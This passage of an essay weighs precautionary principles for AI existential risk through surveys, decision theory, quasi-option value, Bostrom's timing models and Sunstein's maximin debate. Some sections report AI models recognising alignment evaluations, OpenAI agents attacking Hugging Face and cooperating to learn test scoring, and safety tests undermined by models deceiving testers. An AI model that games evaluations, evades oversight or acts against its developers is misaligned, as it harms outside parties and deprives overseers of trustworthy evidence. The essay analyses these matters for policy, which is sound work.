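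The older results in the table are now mainly of historical interest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording and results of the 2023 survey, whose mean was more than three times its median because a minority gave very high answers. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered almost the same question, and their median was in the range of 40% to 60%. People who go to such events are not typical, and selection affects professionals too. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders* points out that people who expect highly capable AI to be far off are less likely to become leaders in AI safety.

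Asking researchers about their worries instead of probabilities gives a calmer picture. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This is consistent with the forecasts, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before the events that now dominate the debate. A newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), suggests more alarm, with more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanting to slow or stop the development of frontier models.

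### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Mandel (2023) observes in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that there is no class of comparable past cases for extinction caused by AI, so people argue from loose analogies. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire from past house fires. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon afterwards, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

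The numbers also change meaning as they circulate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and something broader to others. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10% makes a guess look scientific. Her example is a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". A few lines later, Shendruk gives the deadline as 2030, about six years earlier than the post did. Policymakers can make the same mistake.

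O'Donovan and colleagues object instead that such surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked the question in four ways and got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This shows that the answers don't depend much on the wording, but they could still be consistently wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 question, but these models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

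Defenders of precaution can accept nearly all of this criticism, because the lack of reliable probabilities makes AI a case of deep uncertainty. Showing that an estimate of 10% is baseless does not show that the true probability is close to zero.

That reply is fair, but it also limits what defenders can claim. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, but also that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. A regulator who dismisses low estimates as guesses can't treat high ones as measurements. Comparisons between risks within a survey are probably more useful than the absolute estimates. Mandel reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed eightfold on the probability of extinction from AI, yet both groups rated it about five times as likely as extinction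 from nuclear technology.

### How much evidence a threat needs

Deep uncertainty about a threat justifies acting on it only if there is also some reason to think the threat is real. The lowest standard is that the threat is merely possible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) come close to this standard in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They note that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction from AI but general agreement that it is "non-zero", and conclude that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk. But this standard faces the same objection as Manson's catastrophe principle, because a ban on AI also has a non-zero chance of leaving humanity without the one tool that could have stopped a pandemic. Druzin and colleagues have better evidence than "non-zero" suggests, since they also cite warnings from many experts in the field.

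The philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets a higher standard in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he asks that threats be realistic. In 2011, a seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called for precaution where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". These tests can give different results. Ten years ago, a good theoretical argument that an AI system might hide its abilities from its testers could have made the threat realistic in Gardiner's sense. But an indication is more naturally something observed, and researchers had observed very little of the kind then.

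The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already work this way. They accept many false alarms about heart attacks because a missed one can kill. Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. In his view, the editors had not considered how certain they would need to be before dismissing a danger of that size.

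Price gives a sense of scale with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a technology that could kill everyone should be much safer. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

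Every median in the table is far above that limit. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times higher, so the risk would still deserve attention if that estimate were a thousand times too high. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for a single flight and the other for most of a century. It is still a better answer to the complaint about unreliable numbers than the appeal to deep uncertainty, because experts don't have to agree on a probability if every serious estimate leads to the same decision. A critic can still say that the forecasts are worthless, and so is any margin calculated from them, but would then have no basis for a figure below 1 in 10 million either.

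Price's rule is a guide to which dangers to take seriously, not to when to stop a technology. Taking a danger seriously may mean paying ten people to study it. The rule also has no natural lower limit. If the acceptable probability had to fall in exact proportion to the number of deaths, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 for a crew of seven would become about 1 in 100 trillion for eight billion people, and nobody can show that any activity is that safe.

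### Munthe's black hole

The philosopher Munthe (2019) develops that last problem in *The Black Hole Challenge*. When we don't know enough, we can act now or spend more time and money finding out. With ordinary risks, making a decision eventually matters more than gaining extra certainty. With an existential risk, that point seems never to come, because nothing else we could buy with the money is worth as much as the survival of humanity. Each such risk would then swallow all our resources, like a black hole.

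Munthe compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager and asks why people who find it convincing don't also go to mass, in case hell exists. Häggström has replied that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for any particular hell. Munthe answers that this doesn't settle the question, because we still have to decide how good the evidence must be, which depends on how much we are willing to spend on finding out. He adds that it would be odd to discount a danger for being uncertain when the argument for attending to it is that its size outweighs the uncertainty.

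Munthe sees two possible solutions. One is to define a situation that is "good enough" and to treat further precaution as much harder to justify once we have reached it. If people already lived to 300, for example, almost no added risk would be worth taking to reach 400, but the case would be different if they died at 30. The definition has to be absolute, because a compromise between the available options would still be skewed towards the largest possible harm. Munthe admits that he has no such definition. He prefers a practical solution, in which people set limits and exit points before they start. Without them, he thinks, most people will either refuse to engage with a vague and terrifying danger or be unable to stop once they have begun.

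In practice there is probably a limit to how much a society should sacrifice to prevent its own extinction, since one that stopped paying for hospitals and power stations would also become worse at preventing it. But that limit would still permit enormous sacrifices, so Munthe's demand for further limits still applies. For AI, a government could fund a research programme with a fixed budget and a review date, and state in advance which findings would lead it to tighten, relax or end its precautions. These limits would be partly arbitrary, as Munthe concedes, but that doesn't make them unreasonable, since speed limits are partly arbitrary too.

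### The Trinity test

Decision-makers have previously faced a possible risk to all life. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, physicists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the problem and judged this very unlikely, though Häggström notes that their 1946 report still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". He finds similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it while saying that fully characterising such risks needed further research.

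The comparison can also support the other side, because the atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. More importantly, the physicists could calculate from theory how a nuclear reaction would spread, while AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system's goals form during training. A "probably not" from developers therefore has less support. Trinity was also the first test of a particular physical mechanism, and the answer held for later tests of the same kind, whereas the risk from AI has to be assessed again for each new model.

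A small risk becomes large when it is taken many times. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of advanced AI. If developers applied that limit to each release, and every release carried the full 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35). Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so the calculation shows the danger of reusing his figure for every model. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. That estimate is as hard to check as the others, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives an expected death toll of 8,000.

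### From conjecture to observation

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may impose ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur before any protection is in place. The dilemma is especially severe for catastrophic risks, because the conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Governments therefore have to rely on earlier signs.

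It has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

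The 96% is easy to misread because a model that considers the possibility of a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, and it may not change its behaviour. We would also need to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and good behaviour in tests might carry over. If it were 5%, the model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

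A model's awareness that it is being tested therefore mostly weakens the evidence of safety, and adds less to the evidence of danger. Häggström had argued that safety tests are circular, because their results are trustworthy only if the model lacks the ability or inclination to deceive its testers. This goes too far, since a failed test is informative even if the model suspected it was being tested. A pass is less informative if the model may have suspected a test, which makes it harder for developers to prove their models safe and means that better test scores will not settle the dispute.

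The most striking AI failures of 2026 were informative. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted on real computers outside the company, against their developer's intentions, and hundreds of them cooperated. Before then, a sceptic could say that no AI system had done anything like this outside fiction. Some leading researchers have become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

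But these events are still far from a global catastrophe. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, a much more limited aim than power over people. The episode doesn't show that AI systems form lasting goals of their own, or that they could keep control against determined human opposition. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control on that scale, though they were improving in relevant areas. Coordination among agents is one of the abilities needed, so the July attack weakens that reassurance but doesn't overturn it.

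The threat of serious harm from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions easily meets the tribunal's standard as worded, because people have seen systems act this way. The threat of human extinction meets it less securely. The indications are real, but reaching extinction from them requires extrapolating to systems that don't yet exist. Under Price's rule, they are still more than enough to justify sustained research and preparation. They give much weaker support to a measure as drastic as a permanent ban, which would need a further argument about what is at stake if we wait.

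## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The argument's third premise is that some of the harm from AI would be irreversible. This is loosely true of every technology, since nobody can undo a death or recover a wasted year. The premise supports precaution only if a choice made today would remove options that people will want later, when they know more. Economists worked out in the 1970s why such choices call for caution, and their reasoning also shows when caution is unnecessary.

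### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the development of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government can clear a forest for farming this year or next, but it can't get the same forest back afterwards. If researchers are still learning how valuable the forest is, waiting lets the government decide with better information. The value of that information is called *quasi-option value*. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that this value arises only where there is uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, so it matters even to someone who cares only about the average outcome.

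Suppose an AI system is safe with probability 0.9, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes an irreversible loss of 100. Its developer can deploy it now, or wait one period, learn for certain whether it is safe, and deploy it only if it is.

- Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = 8.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better, because it gives up an expected benefit of 9 to avoid an expected loss of 10. The difference, 1, is the quasi-option value. It is small, so modest changes to the example can make deploying now the better choice.

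| Change to the example | Deploy now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | Wait |
| Waiting has only an 80% chance of revealing the truth | 8 | 7.2 | Deploy |
| Delay costs a further 2 | 8 | 7 | Deploy |
| Withdrawing a harmful system after one period avoids half the loss | 13 | 9 | Deploy |
| The loss is 150, and waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the truth | 3 | 4.5 | Wait |

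If waiting reveals the truth only with probability *q*, it is worth 9*q*, because a developer who has learned nothing after one period shouldn't deploy. Only one period of benefits would be left, so deploying would be worth 9 − 10 = −1. Waiting is therefore better than deploying now only if 9*q* > 8, or *q* > 8/9. Deploying now is also better if delay causes any further loss greater than 1, such as from a rival taking the market. The result depends heavily on irreversibility. In the fourth row, the developer can limit the damage by withdrawing the system, and deploying now is clearly better.

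The last row matters most for AI. With a loss of 150, a one-in-three chance of learning the truth makes waiting as good as deploying. Once the loss reaches 180, deploying now is worth nothing, and any chance of learning makes waiting worthwhile. The objection that a short pause would teach people very little is therefore good for ordinary products but weak when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a pause teaches them nothing, however, they face the same bad bet when it ends. As the OECD notes, delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. Defenders of such a delay should justify it as a ban, since it amounts to one.

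### Whether more uncertainty calls for more caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) prove in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that expecting to learn more about a risk doesn't always justify being more careful in the meantime. They consider a product whose harm depends on accumulated use, as with greenhouse gases, and compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects better scientific information later.

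That expectation has two opposite effects. The better-informed society can later adjust its behaviour to the facts, which makes it better off and gives it less reason to make sacrifices now. But how much it uses the product later will also depend on what scientists discover, so its exposure to the risk becomes more variable, and it may want to prepare by using less today.

Which effect is larger depends on the society's utility function *v*, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Its *risk aversion*, −*v″*/*v′*, measures how much they dislike gambles. Its *prudence*, −*v‴*/*v″*, measures how strongly they save when the future becomes less certain. Leaving irreversibility aside, better information justifies more caution today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. In a common type of utility function with a risk-aversion parameter γ, risk aversion at consumption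 *x* is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition is then γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, which holds only if γ is at most 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they fall on both sides of this threshold.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the society can't remove what it has accumulated. With γ = 2, the effects of better information and irreversibility conflict, and the overall result is ambiguous. Gollier and colleagues assume that people can assign probabilities, so their proof doesn't cover deep uncertainty. It does show that expecting to know more later is a poor argument for precaution unless something irreversible could happen first.

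In 2006, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the *irreversible harm precautionary principle*. When regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. Like an insurance premium, this payment can be too high. The rule is therefore more demanding than the Rio Declaration, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but much less demanding than a requirement to prove safety.

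### Which steps in AI are hard to reverse

Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the clearest example of an irreversible step. Anyone can copy the file, so the developer can't recall it or repair every copy. A developer who keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can withdraw the model quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Withdrawal doesn't undo harm already done, but it limits how many people are harmed.

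Dependence on AI is a matter of degree. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. In their economic model, each sector that adopts AI has some chance of being unable to switch back. This is more realistic than treating adoption as either reversible or irreversible, though the chance probably rises over time as staff forget the old methods and employers stop training people in them.

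Loss of control to an AI system that can resist correction is irreversible almost by definition, so the main dispute is over how likely it is. Training a model and keeping it in the laboratory is mostly reversible, because the developer can delete it. However, deletion does not help if a thief has already copied the weights, and it does not undo harm the model caused during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

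The third premise is therefore true of only some steps. It supports much more caution about publishing a powerful model's weights than about offering the same model through a service that its developer can switch off.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Dependence is especially hard to manage because people often notice its dangers late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they find out, so much relies on it that change is slow and expensive. Precaution is one response, but Collingridge preferred a form of trial and error, with small steps and flexible designs that limit the damage from mistakes.

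The dilemma exposes a weakness in the case for waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI. In their model, a disaster may be coming, and each year without one makes people more confident that none is. A sector should adopt AI once the immediate gain exceeds the expected lasting loss, which depends on the chance of disaster and the chance of being unable to switch back. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows.

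Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the potential damage is large, faster improvement in AI can justify slower adoption. More capable systems do more damage when people misuse them, and a short delay gives up only a small part of very large long-run gains. They also find that companies adopt AI too fast if they bear only part of the damage.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover AI's harms only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, does damage of 30 per period if it is harmful, and the future counts as much as the present. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile up to a one-in-three chance that AI is harmful. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals whether it is harmful after one period. If people can then abandon AI, immediate full adoption is best up to a 50% chance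 of harm, because the value of learning can outweigh an expected loss at first. If they can't abandon it, the limit falls to 20%, above which a slower start is better.

Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans is probably right about those. But no one can learn from a trial that ends in human extinction, and developers can look for some dangerous abilities in a laboratory. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face taught them a good deal about groups of agents.

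Small trials are a poor safeguard against harms that appear only at scale, such as cheating that spreads between agents or a slow build-up of dependence. In the two-period example, suppose the developer first offers the system to a tenth of its users, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss. If the trial shows whether the system is harmful, this plan is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9, almost as much as waiting. But if the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harmful system, the developer will usually release that system to everyone else. The plan is then worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 90) = 0.8, far below the 8 from an immediate full launch.

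In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result even if the company knows more than the regulator, bears too little of the harm or gains too much from success. A company that goes slower than the limit does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society. The proof assumes that nobody can ever scale the technology back, which is reasonable for published weights but too pessimistic for a hosted service.

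### The cost of delay

Delay also causes irreversible harm, because some people will die who would have lived if progress had been faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that each year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible future lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. He estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

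Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now, which makes the case for waiting much weaker. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

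A choice between launching now and never launching ignores the possibility of making AI safer first. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Each year of waiting gives each person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk from AI is falling fast enough. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

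If the initial risk is 50%, the best choice under this formula is to launch immediately when research cuts the risk by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait is 9.4 years when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 3.9 years when it cuts the risk by 50% a year. After the 9.4-year wait, the launch would still carry a 19% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's more elaborate models include people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and changes in the pace of safety research. He expects this research to advance fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. In many of these models, the best course is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

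*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that safety research should wait for stronger models, because postponing it leaves people unprotected against the models that arrive in the meantime. In the paper's main scenario, an early pause for research is best, even if the research would become three times as productive later. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and the earlier findings would have gone out of date. Whether both conditions hold is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between branches of safety research.

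### Replies to Bostrom

In his response, *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger ones, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. One critic, replying to a forum version of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, objected that the calculation is technically correct but assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Another pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a count of their own remaining years leaves out both wishes.

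Bostrom answered that he had deliberately limited the paper to one part of a larger moral question and wouldn't endorse this viewpoint as the whole answer. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it greatly limits what anyone can conclude from it about policy. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. And the benefits may not require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that less powerful AI might produce effective treatments for ageing, and that the best launch date for superintelligence could then be much later.

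The irreversible cost of delay doesn't cancel the quasi-option value either. Deaths during a delay are permanent, but a society that waits this year can still launch next year, whereas a launch that kills everyone leaves no one to make another decision. The two-period example already includes a permanent cost of waiting, because the developer never recovers the first period's benefit. Bostrom's argument is therefore best understood as a claim about the size of that cost. The claim is serious, and anyone who proposes a delay of decades should have an answer to it.

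He also warns, more practically, that a pause may not stay temporary. A government might extend it repeatedly because an imminent danger always seems worse than a distant one. A political campaign might also make the technology unacceptable. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be the hardest to end, because AI development could not continue anywhere. A pause with exceptions has other dangers, such as moving the work to military projects or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress afterwards could also be more sudden than without one.

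A pause therefore has quasi-option value only if people can end it when the evidence justifies doing so. Bostrom's model with safety tests suggests one way to arrange this, in which developers test the system repeatedly instead of fixing a launch date. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the model, this does better than launching without such tests. It requires decision-makers who will act on the results, whether these favor launching or waiting, and tests that a dangerous system can't easily pass. Such tests are harder to design now that models often infer that they may be in a test.

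## Choosing by the worst case

Most calculations about when to launch AI need a probability of disaster, and under deep uncertainty nobody has a reliable one. The *maximin* rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The strongest philosophical defence of precaution under deep uncertainty relies on this rule, though only in special circumstances.

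### Gardiner's core principle

In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. Option A leads to either $100 or getting shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Getting shot is far worse than a slap, so maximin selects B. As Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, A might be the better choice if you knew that it was 99.99999% likely to pay $100 and that B was just as likely to end in a slap. If you don't know the odds, B looks like the only sensible choice.

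As a rule for every decision, maximin is hopeless. A government that tried to eliminate the worst case for all pandemics might have to keep everyone at home indefinitely. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, recommended it only for decisions with three features, which Gardiner adopts as conditions:

1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
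2. The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that are unacceptable.

The choice between A and B meets all three conditions, since you don't know the odds, an extra $50 matters little, and getting shot is unacceptable. Gardiner's *core precautionary principle* is that when a decision meets them and the threats are realistic, we should take precautions against the worst case.

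He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified, and the philosopher Jon Elster had used similar reasoning against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein remarks that the examples of crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. This shows how easily people misjudge whether a technology meets the conditions, though it doesn't refute the principle. People could also misjudge AI, by wrongly concluding either that it meets the conditions or that it doesn't.

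*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single decision rule captures what careful people do, and offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation as a better guide. That may well be true of precaution in general, but Gardiner's conditions are still useful for AI because they show where the case for worst-case reasoning is weakest.

### AI and the three conditions

AI meets the third condition most easily, at least for the worst long-term risks. Almost anyone would find human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems unacceptable. A shared flaw that shut down services for a million people would be terrible, but societies accept some risk of disasters on that scale, for example when they build cities on fault lines.

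The first condition roughly holds. Sunstein separates *pure* uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about the probability, from *bounded* uncertainty, where people know a range but not where in it the probability lies. Estimates of an AI catastrophe run from well under 1% to more than 20%, partly because forecasters define it differently. A range that wide is not much better than no probability. Sunstein also warns against assuming that the future will resemble the past, a habit that the economist John Maynard Keynes noticed in people who can't calculate the odds. People may conclude that AI won't cause horrific harm because earlier technologies didn't.

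The demand for realistic threats is hard to reconcile with this condition. Anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is giving it a low probability, which Sunstein calls a conceptual puzzle if nobody has probabilities. Hopster, a philosopher who discusses the same difficulty in climate policy, argues that it can be solved. Perhaps the simplest solution is that we can know a probability is above some low limit without knowing how far above. But then the uncertainty is bounded, and maximin is best suited to cases where we know nothing about the probabilities.

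The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the potential gains from AI are so large. Sunstein writes that if we eliminate AI's worst cases, we will also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls such gains "wonders" and treats them as the counterpart of catastrophes. Whether people can reasonably ignore them depends on the minimum they would otherwise have. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is now. For someone with an incurable disease, the minimum under a ban on advanced AI is an early death, so that person has good reason to care about gains beyond that minimum.

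A defender of the principle could weaken the condition, and Gardiner seems to do this himself. He argues that climate change meets it because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are said to be manageable, especially compared with the potential costs of climate change. Comparing costs with losses in this way is a much less demanding test than requiring that we care little about what we give up. AI could pass the weaker test too, since extinction is worse than almost any delay. But the test would then justify almost any sacrifice, which brings back Munthe's black hole.

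It is better to keep the condition and apply it to particular precautions. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up nearly all the possible gains, while a few months of testing before each release would give up much less. A limit on superintelligence alone would still let researchers develop medical AI. The core principle can therefore support testing and short delays without supporting a ban, even though the threat is the same.

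### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under deep uncertainty, starting with the weakest, which is that Gardiner's version is trivial. Of course we should pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Real precautions are rarely so cheap, so the interesting question is whether to follow maximin when it costs a great deal. Anyone who says yes has to abandon the second condition, which Sunstein thinks is far from obviously right.

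Economists raised the second objection against Rawls, arguing that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life because of a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, and maximin is for cases without them. The objection still has some force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators knew only that the chance of a disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would require them to eliminate the risk, whatever the cost.

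The third objection is that deep uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

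Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help either. He considers it arbitrary, because the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would each have a 50% chance, but if we split the second into "modest benefits" and "great benefits", the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%.

The last and strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range for the probability of harm, such as between 1% and 5%. Sunstein largely accepts this, but adds that cases of pure uncertainty do arise and that we face some now.

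### Breakeven analysis

When uncertainty is bounded, *breakeven analysis* is a simpler method than maximin. Regulators ask how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost, and whether the true benefit could be smaller than that. Sunstein's example is a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, regulators should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Some uses of AI may have costs and benefits like these.

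Breakeven analysis fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap. Suppose a technology's costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion, or even human extinction, while its benefits could be anything from zero to $2 trillion. Sunstein concludes that breakeven analysis can't settle such a case, and the long-term question about AI looks very similar.

The method can still help clarify the narrower question of whether to delay the launch of superintelligence by a year. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day of its launch, an assumption that strongly favors the critics of delay. With a world population of 8 billion, a one-year delay would then break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points (62 million ÷ 8 billion). The figure would be lower if we also counted future generations.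 Using this threshold requires an estimate of how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, but not of the total risk. The reduction is also hard to estimate, but researchers can at least say what they would do with the year.

### Where Sunstein ends up

Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we lose by avoiding it, rather than adopting maximin as a general rule. We can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose that permitting a technology, rather than banning it, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require the ban, but a society that can easily bear the loss should permit the technology. If two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, he would choose by the best case, a rule known as *maximax*.

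He also worries that if a society spends heavily to eliminate each of 1,000 possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for hazards that are merely very bad but have a 90% chance of happening. He finds indirect support in experiments on how people want to share out goods. Most participants wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. For risk, this suggests ruling out intolerable outcomes first and then pursuing gains.

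In the hardest cases, Sunstein thinks no simple rule is enough and someone has to make a judgement. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. He writes "so be it" about the possibility that we end up taking too many precautions.

The paper's conclusion is too relaxed, given its warning about AI's extraordinary gains. Excessive precautions could cause a great many deaths if they delayed medical treatments. Its two questions are more helpful than its conclusion because they at least distinguish a cheap safeguard from a ban.

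### From *Laws of Fear* to *Averting Catastrophe*

This sympathy for precaution may seem odd, because Sunstein is probably the principle's best-known critic. He argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that taking precautions against everything would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing. He rejected the strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because it leads "in no direction at all", and in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he called the principle incoherent and potentially paralysing.

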